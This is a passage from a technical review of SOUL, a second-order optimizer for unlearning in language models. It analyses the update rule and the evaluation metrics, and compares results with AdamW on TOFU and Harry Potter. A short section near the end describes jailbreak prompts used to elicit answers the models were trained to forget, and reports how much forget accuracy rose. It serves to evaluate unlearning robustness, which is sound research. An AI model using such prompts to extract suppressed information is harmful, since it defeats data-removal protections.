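|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forget set | 85.25% | 84.25% | 10.25% |
| Overlap with the true answers, forget set | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
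| Membership attack (AUC) | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy on retain set | 85.75% | 86.00% | 72.25% |
| Accuracy on real authors | 89.00% | 85.00% | 78.00% |

The Newton step caused almost no forgetting. The model correctly answered only four fewer of the 400 forget questions, and its accuracy on questions about real authors, which it was supposed to retain, fell by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method being static and one-shot. They then use a curvature-scaled step that takes less compute and repeat it many times, which is the idea behind SOUL.

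Their diagnosis is plausible, since the two-weight example predicts a large shortfall when the forget set is large and the Hessian comes from the full loss. But an update that leaves the model nearly unchanged may point in the wrong direction or may only be too short, and a single setting is not enough to tell which. Heavy damping also shortens the step. The comparison with SOUL does not isolate the effect of curvature either, because SOUL trained for five epochs on a loss that included the retain set. The table does show that this influence step, as Jia and colleagues computed it, does not bring a language model close to the retrained one.

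### Influence estimates on larger models

Influence formulas are also used to trace a model's output back to the training examples behind it. If they estimated the effect of training data well for this purpose, implementation details might explain the TOFU failure.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the computation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to a vision model with 300 million. Its influence estimates were competitive with those of iterative methods that use much more compute, which is good evidence that the inverse-Hessian product can be approximated efficiently at scale. This does not show whether the formula, even when computed accurately, predicts the effect of deleting the data.

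Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found little support for one-step Newton removal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then tested whether influence scores could identify the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. They used two approximations of the inverse Hessian, LiSSA and DataInf, and a version with no Hessian, which only measures how well two gradients align. When 8% of the training data was harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful 0.1% of the time without a Hessian, 0.3% with LiSSA and 7.3% with DataInf. It was harmful 97.7% of the time when examples were ranked by comparing the model's internal activations for the training example and the answer.

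LiSSA and the Hessian-free version scored nearly the same in most tests. Li and colleagues argue that when a Hessian has few curved directions, the damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so multiplying by it only rescales the gradient. This explanation fits the scores but is incomplete, because it holds only in the flat directions. In the few sharply curved directions, which matter most for protecting the retain set, the damped inverse still shrinks the gradient strongly. DataInf did clearly better than the Hessian-free version in some tests and worse in others.

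They also checked the assumption of convergence. During fine-tuning, the weights kept moving away from their starting point after the training and validation losses had levelled off, so there was no obvious point at which to call the model converged. The size of a weight change also predicted very little about behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the Llama 2 weights the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled barely rose with the harmless data and rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful data.

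These experiments test attribution, and a method that fails at attribution could still work for removal. Li and colleagues counted an example as influential if it belonged to the expected category, and did not retrain a model without it to see what changed. A removal step also sums hundreds of gradients, so errors that ruin the ranking of single examples may partly average out.

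## What the second-order optimizer SOUL computes

Jia and colleagues said their influence step failed on TOFU because it was a single step. SOUL (second-order unlearning) instead takes about 2,000 small steps on the same task and scales each one by a running estimate of curvature. It takes its update rule from *Sophia*, a pre-training optimizer that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced as a faster alternative to Adam, and applies it to unlearning losses.

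### Sophia's update rule

Liu and colleagues start from a loss with two weights that curves about 69 times as sharply along one weight as along the other, so again no single learning rate suits plain gradient descent. They simplify Adam to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose each weight's direction. Sign descent bounces back and forth across the steep direction and moves slowly along the flat one. Newton's method progresses at a similar rate in both directions, but here it reaches a saddle point because the curvature is negative along part of its path.

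Sophia divides by the curvature and then limits the result. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $h$ of a curvature estimate $\hat h$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_2 h_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat h_t,$$

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\, \epsilon\}},\, 1\right).$$

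Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the clip function limits each value to the range $[-1, 1]$. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ controls how often values are clipped. Where the curvature estimate is negative or tiny, the quotient becomes huge and is clipped to ±1, so Sophia falls back on sign descent. Liu and colleagues advise tuning $\gamma$ until between 10% and 50% of the weights are updated without clipping. Otherwise the curvature has little or no effect on the step.

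In the original paper's pre-training runs, Sophia reached the same loss as AdamW in half the steps, with less than 5% extra time per step. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports more difficulty using it in existing training pipelines for two other language models, BERT and T5. On BERT, there were numerical failures during tuning. On T5, training diverged at higher learning rates or gave poor results until the setup was adjusted. Sophia's constants evidently need retuning from one task to the next, and unlearning differs greatly from pre-training.

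### SOUL's algorithm

One SOUL step goes as follows, with the constants that Jia and colleagues report:

1. Compute the gradient of the unlearning loss on a batch of one example.
2. Add it to the running average $m$ with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, which gives most of the weight to the last ten or so gradients.
3. Estimate the curvature for each weight and add it to $h$ with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a memory of about twenty steps.
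4. Divide $m$ by the larger of $\gamma h$ and $\epsilon$, with $\gamma = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$.
5. Clip the quotient to the range from −1 to 1.
6. Multiply by the learning rate and change the weights, in ascent mode for forget data and in descent mode for retain data.

In the last step of the published listing, the optimizer takes the gradient of the GradDiff loss, which already has a minus sign on its forget part, and then ascends on forget data. If it did exactly that, the two signs would cancel and the model would learn the forget set again, which clearly didn't happen. Two readings make sense. The optimizer could descend on the combined GradDiff loss, or it could take separate steps up the forget set's training loss and down the retain set's.

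The two readings can give different updates. Suppose that for some weight the training loss has slope 0.3 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set, with equal weighting. The combined slope is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, and after clipping the weight moves up by $\eta$. With separate steps, it moves up by $\eta$ and then back down to where it started. The listing keeps only one gradient average, which fits the combined reading better.

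With PO there is no ascent. SOUL simply descends on the refusal loss and the retain loss together.

### Why repeating the step might help

The influence formula looks like a Newton step with the sign reversed, so Jia and colleagues read it as one second-order ascent step on the forget set. A single step has errors from the Taylor expansion and the approximate Hessian. They expect SOUL to reduce these errors by taking many steps, each with a fresh gradient.

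This is correct for descent on the retain loss, which stops only where the retain gradient is zero. A poor curvature estimate can slow that descent but can't change where it ends, provided the estimate stays positive and the steps are not too long. But ascent on the forget loss coincides with descent on the retain loss at the original model only because the two gradients cancel there, and they no longer cancel after one step.

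In the earlier example with two weights, the influence formula left weight $b$ at 0.826 when it should have reached 0. The table shows the results of repeating the step with the same Hessian, recomputing either the retain gradient or the forget gradient each time.

| Steps taken | $b$, descending on the retain loss | $b$, ascending on the forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
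| 2 | 0.751 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 0.621 | −0.208 |
| 10 | 0.350 | −57.5 |

Repeated descent slowly approaches the retrained model. Repeated ascent passes it between the third and fourth steps and then diverges. SOUL with GradDiff combines the two, and the retain term limits some of the divergence. But at the retrained model the retain gradient is zero and the forget gradient generally isn't, so GradDiff keeps changing the parameters. Repeated steps can correct for errors in the Hessian, but not for an objective whose minimum lies elsewhere.

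### A squared gradient in place of the Hessian

The main text of the SOUL paper describes $h$ as an average of the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which for the ordinary training loss equals the Fisher information. In the appendix, Jia and colleagues write that the estimate is the elementwise square of the gradient, refreshed at every step. Whether the two descriptions agree depends on which gradient SOUL squares.

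Sophia's estimator also squares a gradient, but one made for the purpose. It draws answers $\hat y$ from the model's own predictions, computes the average gradient $\hat g$ that those answers would give, and returns

$$\hat h = B\,\hat g \odot \hat g$$

for a batch of $B$ examples. Drawing the answers from the model makes this an estimate of the Fisher diagonal. It also makes the expected gradient zero, so the cross terms between examples vanish on average, and the factor $B$ makes up for the shrinking of the squared gradient through averaging. Squaring the gradient for the data set's own answers gives at best the empirical Fisher.

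For a model that chooses between two answers and gives probability $p$ to the one in the data, the true curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output score is $p(1-p)$, while the squared gradient for the data's answer is $(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of the data's answer | True curvature | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

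Unlearning moves the model down this table. At the start, the model has memorized the forget set, and the squared gradient is far below the true curvature. The two match only partway through. By the end, the model assigns the old answers very low probability, and the squared gradient is far above the true curvature.

The running times suggest that SOUL did not sample answers from the model. Sampling would require a second gradient at every step, which would roughly double the work, yet SOUL with GradDiff took 30 minutes on TOFU, the same as AdamW. Reusing the gradient from step 1 adds almost no computation.

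Reusing the gradient to estimate curvature also makes the step depend on the scale of the loss. Doubling a loss doubles its gradient and its Hessian, so an exact Newton step stays the same. But the squared gradient quadruples, so dividing the gradient by it halves the step. In GradDiff, the retain weight $\lambda$ is chosen by grid search, and tuning it changes the curvature estimate by a different factor than it changes the true Hessian.

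Other software may implement Sophia differently. The optimizer library Optax defaults to Hutchinson's estimator, which multiplies the actual Hessian by random vectors, and refreshes the estimate every ten steps. This estimate would be more faithful but not obviously more useful here, because gradient ascent flips the sign of the Hessian, so many entries would be negative and the update would fall back on sign descent for those weights.

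### Comparison with Adam

Adam keeps an average of squared gradients too. Without weight decay, its step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\hat v$ is that average and the hats mark a correction for having started both averages at zero. Taking SOUL's estimate to be the square of the gradient it already has, the two rules compare as follows.

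| | AdamW in the SOUL experiments | SOUL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of gradients | $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | $\beta_1 = 0.9$ |
| Average of squared gradients | $\beta_2 = 0.999$, about 1,000 steps | $\beta_2 = 0.95$, about 20 steps |
| Correction for starting at zero | Yes | No |
| Divide by | Square root of the average | 0.04 times the average |
| Limit on the result | None | ±1 |

Adam and SOUL collect the same information, but Adam takes the square root and SOUL omits it. Adam's quotient is close to ±1 for any steady gradient, whatever its size. Before clipping, SOUL's quotient has magnitude $25/|g|$ for a steady gradient $g$, so weights with larger gradients should move less. A curvature correction is supposed to do this, but the effect reaches the weights only if clipping doesn't change the quotient.

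### How often the clip takes effect

The thresholds below are calculated from the printed constants, not measured. Jia and colleagues don't report what share of the weights they clipped.

The curvature term $0.04h$ exceeds $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ only where $h$ is above $2.5\times10^{-4}$. For a steady gradient $g$ we have $m = g$ and $h = g^2$, which gives four ranges:

| Size of the steady gradient | Step |
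|---|---|
| Below 0.00001 | $\eta g/\epsilon$: ordinary gradient descent |
| 0.00001 to 0.016 | ±η; the curvature term is below $\epsilon$ and has no effect |
| 0.016 to 25 | ±η; the clip removes the effect of curvature |
| Above 25 | $25\eta/|g|$ in size: curvature shortens the step |

So curvature changes the step only for weights whose own gradient is larger than 25, which is very large for a single weight in a model with 7 billion. If the full gradient vector has a norm of 1, a typical entry is about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, which is right at the boundary between ordinary gradient descent and sign descent.

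Real gradients fluctuate, and positive and negative ones partly cancel in $m$ while their squares all add to $h$. This makes the step smaller, but usually not enough to avoid clipping. A weight whose gradients are typically around 0.1 has $h = 0.01$, and its average gradient $m$ must fall below 0.0004 in magnitude for the step not to be clipped. If the gradients' signs are purely random, the magnitude of $m$ is typically about 0.023, more than fifty times that threshold.

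The number of weights that curvature can affect is also limited, whatever the pattern of gradients, because the values of $h$ over all weights sum to roughly the average squared norm of the gradient. At a norm of 1, at most 4,000 weights can have $h$ above $2.5\times10^{-4}$. At a norm of 10, at most 400,000 can, or one in 17,500. Curvature has no effect on the updates to the other weights.

All of this assumes that the printed formula is accurate. That formula has no batch factor, but Sophia's code does. The official implementation's instructions, reproduced in the software index ecosyste.ms' *Sophia* entry, set the factor to the number of sequences times the number of tokens in each. LMFlow, a toolkit that copies the official optimizer, uses a default factor of 5,120 and a default of 0.04 for the constant that multiplies the curvature. SOUL's $\gamma$ is also 0.04, so SOUL may have inherited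 the value from code that uses it together with a large batch factor.

| Batch factor | Steady gradients clipped up to | Most weights curvature could affect, at gradient norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as printed | 25 | 4,000 |
| 50, the tokens of one answer | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| 5,120, the default in the code | 0.0049 | 20 million |

Even 20 million is only 0.3% of the weights. But with the default factor and a gradient norm of 10, the ceiling rises to 2 billion, which is too high to rule much out. The printed rule amounts to sign descent for most of the weights that move appreciably. Whether this also holds in the actual runs depends on the factor and the size of the gradients, and counting the clipped weights during a single run would show whether it does.

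If most steps are signs, SOUL is mostly doing sign descent, the simplified form of Adam that Liu and colleagues built Sophia to improve on.

### The distance from the influence formula

Jia and colleagues note that Sophia's rule reduces to a Newton step with a diagonal Hessian when there is no clipping, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ goes to zero. SOUL uses clipping and sets $\gamma$ to 0.04 and $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, whereas Sophia set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$.

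The two methods also use curvature from different losses. The influence formula uses the Hessian of the training loss at the original model, which covers all the training data, usually mostly the retain set. SOUL squares gradients of the unlearning loss at the current weights. Under GradDiff, these gradients combine the forget and retain terms, so $h$ may be large because the weight matters to the retain set, because it matters to the forget set, or because a recent example was unusual. Only the first is a reason to protect the weight. The estimate is also diagonal, so it ignores interactions between weights.

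The objectives move the model even further from the retrained model. PO's loss is lowest when the model refuses every question about the forget set, whereas the retrained model would guess. NPO's loss keeps falling as the old answers become less probable, even after their probability drops below the retrained model's. GradDiff also overshoots. One printed example asks for a well-regarded book by one of TOFU's invented authors, and after SOUL with GradDiff the model answers with a row of brackets. A model never trained on that author would more likely make up a title.

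### A useful optimizer with the wrong derivation

SOUL may still work well for reasons other than the ones that motivated it. It limits each weight's step to $\eta$, which is valuable in unlearning because the gradients of an unbounded forget loss can grow as the model deteriorates. Adam's scaling also helps for reasons that, according to Liu and colleagues, nobody yet understands well.

In the two-weight example, taking many steps, as SOUL does, helps even without curvature. Suppose plain sign descent is run on GradDiff with $\lambda = 2$, the value Jia and colleagues used for SOUL on TOFU. Both weights fall together at first. Weight $a$ then settles near −0.05, because the retain loss is steep in $a$, while $b$ continues to 0. When $b$ reaches 0, the retain loss is 0.014, compared with 0.034 for the influence formula. The retain loss stays lower because the retain gradient is applied at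 every step. However, $b$ continues past 0, so someone has to choose when to stop.

AdamW can do the same, so a gain over AdamW needs another explanation. Three differences between the update rules could explain it. When the signs of a weight's gradients are random, Adam's averaging shrinks its typical step to about $0.23\eta$, while SOUL still takes a full step if the average is above $10^{-5}$. At the same nominal learning rate, SOUL therefore moves noisy weights about four times as far. SOUL also barely moves weights with very small gradients, whereas Adam would scale their steps up. Finally, SOUL averages squared gradients over a period fifty times shorter.

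To separate these candidates from curvature, one could delete $h$ from SOUL and keep everything else, so that each step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}(m_t/\epsilon,\, 1).$$

This is a first-order method. If it matched SOUL's unlearning performance after an equally thorough search over $\eta$ and $\lambda$, SOUL's advantage over AdamW would be real but would not come from second-order information.

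## SOUL against AdamW on fictional authors and Harry Potter

Judging by the printed constants, curvature appears to have no effect on most of SOUL's steps. Even so, Jia and colleagues report that SOUL does better than AdamW on three unlearning tasks: forgetting TOFU's invented authors, forgetting the Harry Potter books, and giving fewer toxic answers. On TOFU, the gain is very large with the weakest unlearning objective but almost zero with the best one.

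### Results on TOFU

Jia and colleagues reused the Llama 2 model and the 400 questions about 20 authors from their test of the influence step. They ran GradDiff, PO and NPO with both AdamW and SOUL, for five epochs each. They ran plain gradient ascent only with AdamW.

| | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Real authors | World facts | Membership attack (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 85.75% | 89.00% | 86.32% | 0.789 |
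| Gradient ascent, AdamW | 66.25% | 63.25% | 42.00% | 76.92% | 0.775 |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% | 71.00% | 79.49% | 0.763 |
| GradDiff, SOUL | 10.25% | 72.25% | 78.00% | 82.05% | 0.216 |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 84.62% | 0.791 |
| PO, SOUL | 28.75% | 82.75% | 90.00% | 86.32% | 0.788 |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% | 85.00% | 82.91% | 0.306 |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.00% | 81.25% | 89.00% | 85.47% | 0.227 |

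With GradDiff, the SOUL model gets 250 fewer of the 400 forget questions right than the AdamW model. With PO the difference is 33 questions, and with NPO it is zero. With NPO, the SOUL model's only advantage is slightly better utility. It scores half a point higher on the retain set and correctly answers four more of the 100 questions about real authors and three more of the 117 about world facts. Differences of three or four questions could easily be chance.

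Under PO and NPO, SOUL also gives less overlap than AdamW between the model's answers and the true ones on the retain set, a drawback that the accuracies don't show. Under PO, the overlap is 0.814 with SOUL and 0.905 with AdamW, although retain accuracy is 82.75% with both. Under NPO, the difference is smaller, with an overlap of 0.831 for SOUL and 0.843 for AdamW.

Replacing the AdamW optimizer with SOUL, while keeping the GradDiff objective, lowers forget accuracy by 62.5 points but also lowers the retain-set score by 4.25 points. Keeping AdamW and replacing GradDiff with NPO lowers forget accuracy by 56.75 points and raises the retain-set score by 4.25 points. AdamW with NPO also does better than SOUL with GradDiff on real authors and world facts. Anyone who already uses NPO therefore has little to gain from SOUL in this table.

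### What accuracy and the membership attack measure

The table has no row for a retrained model, although retraining on TOFU takes little compute. The ideal forget accuracy is therefore unknown, and the way Jia and colleagues compute accuracy makes it hard to guess.

Their program turns the model's reply, the true answer and several false answers into vectors that represent meaning. It counts the reply as correct if the true answer is closest to it. If the false answers are the five that TOFU supplies, an unrelated reply should count as correct about one time in six, or 16.7%. Both NPO models scored 16.00%. The printed examples fit this explanation. The SOUL model answers every printed forget question with the same Cyrillic word fragment, while the AdamW model prints slashes and quotation marks or repeats "Rom". Both runs had probably fallen to chance level. If so, GradDiff's 10.25% doesn't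 mean more thorough forgetting than NPO's 16.00%.

The PO scores have a different problem. With AdamW, the average overlap with the true answers on the forget set is 0.088, so at most 18% of the replies can contain half or more of the true answer's words, yet the program counts 37% as correct. Some of these may be short correct replies, but others are probably refusals that are closest to the true answer, perhaps because they repeat the author's name, as in "Rajeev Majumdar's birth date is not something I'm familiar with". Part of the drop from 37.00% to 28.75% could then come from a change in how the model words its refusals. The printed examples do show one real difference, on a question about a book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, which the AdamW model still names and the SOUL model declines to name.

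For the membership attack, Jia and colleagues treat a lower AUC as better, but random guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.216 means the attack is wrong most of the time, because the model now assigns unusually low probability to the forget set. An attacker who reverses every verdict gets $1 - 0.216 = 0.784$, almost exactly the 0.789 that the attack achieved on the original model. For NPO, the reversed AUC is 0.694 with AdamW and 0.773 with SOUL, so someone who suspects unlearning would find the forgotten data more easily after SOUL than after AdamW.

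This doesn't prove that SOUL overshot, because 0.5 may not be the right target. The attack compares the forget set with questions about real authors and world facts. A retrained model would presumably predict well-known facts better than the lives of invented people, so its AUC might also be below 0.5. Finding the actual value would require testing a retrained model.

Under PO, the AUC is 0.79 with either optimizer. Jia and colleagues explain that PO never lowers the probability of the true answer, so the attack can still detect it. By this measure, a model trained with PO learns to refuse without forgetting, even when SOUL is used.

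### A forget quality that rewards any difference

Jia and colleagues also report a score called forget quality, which isn't the score of that name in TOFU. Both apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to truth ratios. But where TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, SOUL's test compares the *forget set with the retain set* in the same unlearned model, and the score is one minus the p-value:

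$$\text{FQ}_{\text{SOUL}} = 1 - p\,(\text{forget set vs. retain set}), \qquad \text{FQ}_{\text{TOFU}} = p\,(\text{unlearned vs. retrained}).$$

This makes some sense, because the original model learned both sets equally well, so their truth ratios should look alike, and its score is low, at 0.36. A retrained model has learned only the retain set, so it should score high. But a model that fails on the forget set in any other way should also score high. GradDiff with SOUL scores 1.00, the best possible value, even though its replies to the printed forget questions are rows of brackets. Both NPO models also score 1.00.

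The score is a poor measure of how large the difference is. By the approximation $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$, with 400 questions in each set, a gap of $D = 0.13$ between the two cumulative curves gives a score that rounds to 1.00, the same score as the largest possible gap of 1. At the low end, an increase in the score can be noise. PO scores 0.72 with AdamW and 0.92 with SOUL, which correspond to p-values of 0.28 and 0.08. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the forgotten and retained authors is therefore not significant in either model, which agrees with the membership attack.

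GradDiff with AdamW scores 0.02, far below the original model. Its p-value is 0.98, so the truth ratios on the two sets are almost identical, and any damage from this run affected both sets similarly.

TOFU's test wouldn't necessarily detect the brackets, because it uses only the probabilities of given answers, not the text the model generates. Suppose GradDiff has made the paraphrased true answer and the five false ones about equally improbable. A retrained model shouldn't favor the true answer either, so the two sets of ratios could look alike, and the model would pass while printing brackets. Maini and colleagues warned about this loophole. But GradDiff lowers the probability of the true answer in particular, and a paraphrase shares many of its words. If the paraphrase ends up much less likely than the false answers, the ratios rise well above the retrained model's and the model fails.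 With 400 questions, it fails if the gap between the two sets of ratios exceeds about 0.10.

TOFU's utility score wouldn't reveal the brackets either, since it covers only questions the model should still answer. A little of the damage does affect those answers. When asked about a retained author from Baku, the GradDiff model trained with SOUL begins "The writer originating from Baku, Azerbaj" and then outputs brackets.

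Even a good score on TOFU's test is weak evidence that a model has lost the information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 for NPO, SimNPO and a related loss on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But adversarial prompts in the same evaluation got a SimNPO model that scored 0.999 to produce answers it was trained to forget.

### Results on Harry Potter

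For the second task, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B on the complete Harry Potter series. They then used 200 passages of up to 512 tokens as the forget set and general web text as the retain set. To test forgetting, they gave each model the openings of 300 excerpts and measured how closely its continuations matched the book's wording, using BLEU (0 to 100) and ROUGE-L (0 to 1). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text, and general accuracy is an average over eight question-answering and reasoning tests.

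The table gives results for openings of 300 tokens, with AdamW before the arrow and SOUL after it.

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, GradDiff | 2.82 → 1.35 | 0.216 → 0.148 | 37.3 → 34.1 | 46.3% → 46.8% |
| OPT, PO | 2.24 → 1.86 | 0.082 → 0.071 | 25.0 → 24.1 | 45.8% → 46.7% |
| OPT, NPO | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 21.1 → 19.8 | 47.2% → 47.5% |
| Llama 2, GradDiff | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.048 → 0.018 | 11.2 → 10.7 | 60.1% → 60.0% |
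| Llama 2, PO | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.075 → 0.050 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 61.1% → 60.1% |
| Llama 2, NPO | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.024 → 0.018 | 10.2 → 9.4 | 61.4% → 60.7% |

SOUL has less overlap with the books than AdamW in every pair that leaves room for improvement, and equal or lower perplexity in all six. The other columns are mixed. On Llama 2, SOUL has lower general accuracy than AdamW for all three objectives, though by only 0.02 points under GradDiff. SOUL also scores lower in five of the six pairs on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. With 100-token openings, the Llama 2 model trained with NPO has more ROUGE-L overlap under SOUL (0.017) than under AdamW (0.012).

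Llama 2 also hardly recited the books before unlearning, scoring a BLEU of 3.5 and a ROUGE-L of 0.16 on these openings, so there was little to reduce. Jia and colleagues highlight the drop in BLEU from 0.63 to 0.42 under GradDiff, a difference of 0.21 points on a 100-point scale.

A low score isn't necessarily good, either. A model that had never read Harry Potter would continue a scene in ordinary English and share some words with the real text by accident. The OPT model trained with NPO scores zero on both measures, which plausible prose would be unlikely to do. In the printed examples from Llama 2, GradDiff with AdamW produces "what what what", and GradDiff with SOUL produces strings of digits. PO gives a more useful result. With AdamW the model keeps writing about Harry and Slytherin, and with SOUL it says in all three examples that copyright prevents it from continuing.

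In the detoxification task, SOUL with PO made Llama 2's answers less toxic than AdamW with PO did, and general accuracy was at least as high. But with GradDiff, the printed replies were equally unpleasant with either optimizer.

### Tuning and repeated runs

Jia and colleagues chose the learning rate and the retain weight $\lambda$ by grid search, separately for each method. The resulting values of $\lambda$ differ widely within the pairs:

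| $\lambda$ with AdamW / with SOUL | GradDiff | PO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 0.3 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 5 / 1 |
| Harry Potter, OPT | 2 / 5 | 5 / 0.1 | 5 / 5 |
| Harry Potter, Llama 2 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Using different values of $\lambda$ can be fair, because the best value for one optimizer may not be the best for another. *SEPS* (2025) instead fixes both loss weights at 1 and the learning rate at $10^{-5}$ for every method it tests on TOFU. That is reasonable for comparing losses under AdamW, but it would be a poor way to compare optimizers, because the same learning rate moves the weights by different amounts under different optimizers.

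Jia and colleagues report neither the ranges they searched nor how they chose the best settings. Forgetting and utility trade off, so "best" could mean almost any balance between them. With PO on OPT, the retain weight is fifty times smaller for SOUL than for AdamW. A smaller retain weight makes training favor refusal more strongly, which alone might explain the lower overlap with the books.

SOUL may also have had more settings to tune. Jia and colleagues say in one place that they used Sophia's defaults, and in another that they chose the values of its four constants because those values worked best for unlearning. AdamW kept its standard averaging constants.

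For GradDiff on TOFU, the difference in $\lambda$ can't explain why AdamW forgot less than SOUL, because AdamW had the smaller retain weight and should have forgotten more. Step length is a more likely explanation. Gradient ascent with AdamW had no retain term and its loss has no lower bound, yet at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ the model still answered 66.25% of the forget questions. NPO with AdamW ran at $2\times10^{-5}$, five times as high, and forgot as much as SOUL did. Perhaps AdamW hadn't moved the weights far enough in five epochs. SOUL's update rule can move weights with noisy gradients several times as far as AdamW's at the same nominal learning rate.

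However, in Jia and colleagues' per-epoch curves, retain accuracy under gradient ascent drops sharply at the end, so a longer or faster run would probably have ruined the model. GradDiff with AdamW had already lost 18 points on real authors while forgetting little. The grid search may have tried higher learning rates and rejected them because they damaged the model, in which case SOUL's advantage with GradDiff is real. A plot of utility against forgetting for each optimizer, covering every setting tried, including the rejected ones, would show whether this happened and be far more informative than one chosen point per method.

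Most of these doubts don't apply to two of the comparisons, GradDiff and NPO on Harry Potter with Llama 2. In each, SOUL and AdamW used the same learning rate, number of epochs and $\lambda$. Under NPO, SOUL's BLEU score was about half of AdamW's, which was already tiny. Under GradDiff, it was a third lower. SOUL also had slightly better perplexity in both cases. Equal learning rates don't guarantee equal step sizes, but these are the cleanest comparisons in the paper, and they slightly favour SOUL.

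How an optimizer combines the forget and retain gradients also matters, and SOUL's published listing doesn't make clear how it does this. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, trained the same kind of Llama 2 model to forget 20 TOFU authors, using refusals plus a retain loss. Utility was 57.2 out of 100 when they added the two gradients and took one joint step, and 74.0 when they took separate steps on forget and retain data, with only slightly less forgetting. These are averages over five runs with different forget sets. They didn't test SOUL, but their result means that a comparison of SOUL with AdamW also has to hold the update scheme fixed, because a gain of this size could otherwise come from the scheme.

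Jia and colleagues report one value for each score, without repeated seeds or error bars, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged their TOFU results over five seeds. For GradDiff, the gap of 62.5 points is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. For PO, the gap is 8.25 points, and sampling error over 400 questions gives it a standard error of about 3.3 points. The gap is therefore about two and a half standard errors, before accounting for variation between runs. The utility gains under NPO are small enough that a second seed might easily reverse them.

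### Jailbreak prompts

Jia and colleagues also added jailbreak prompts on TOFU, such as a question and answer from the retain set, to try to elicit the forgotten answers. Forget accuracy under GradDiff rose from 10.25% to 16.00% with SOUL and stayed at 72.25% with AdamW (72.75% in the main results). Under PO it rose from 28.75% to 31.25% with SOUL and stayed at 37.00% with AdamW. Under NPO both models started at 16.00%, and accuracy rose to 20.00% with SOUL and 25.00% with AdamW. They acknowledge that they did not test robustness comprehensively and that their unoptimized prompts may be weak attacks.

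### Reruns by other researchers

SOUL has had few independent tests. Later papers often cite it but compare against other methods. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) lists ten competing methods on TOFU and five on WMDP, but omits SOUL from both lists. Lang and colleagues compare Adam with gradient-free and hybrid optimizers on TOFU, but don't include Sophia. The SOUL paper's three tasks don't include unlearning hazardous knowledge.

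The most useful rerun is in *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Korea University. The paper tests AdamW and Sophia on TOFU with three objectives, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and two forget sets, over three seeds and ten epochs. Its version of Sophia differs from SOUL's only in using Hutchinson's estimate of the actual Hessian instead of squared gradients. If true curvature is what helps, this version should do at least as well as SOUL's.

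The overall score is the harmonic mean of the memorization, privacy and utility scores, so one bad result pulls it down. The comparison also includes SOAP, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. Each cell below gives the results for AdamW / Sophia / SOAP.

| | 1B model, 10 authors | 1B model, 20 authors | 3B model, 10 authors | 3B model, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.58 / 0.61 |
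| NPO | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Retrained model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Choi and colleagues write that Sophia outperforms AdamW, but their table only partly supports this. Sophia is ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, behind in four and level in one. It is ahead in all six comparisons with 10 authors, but in only one with 20 authors, the task that the SOUL paper used.

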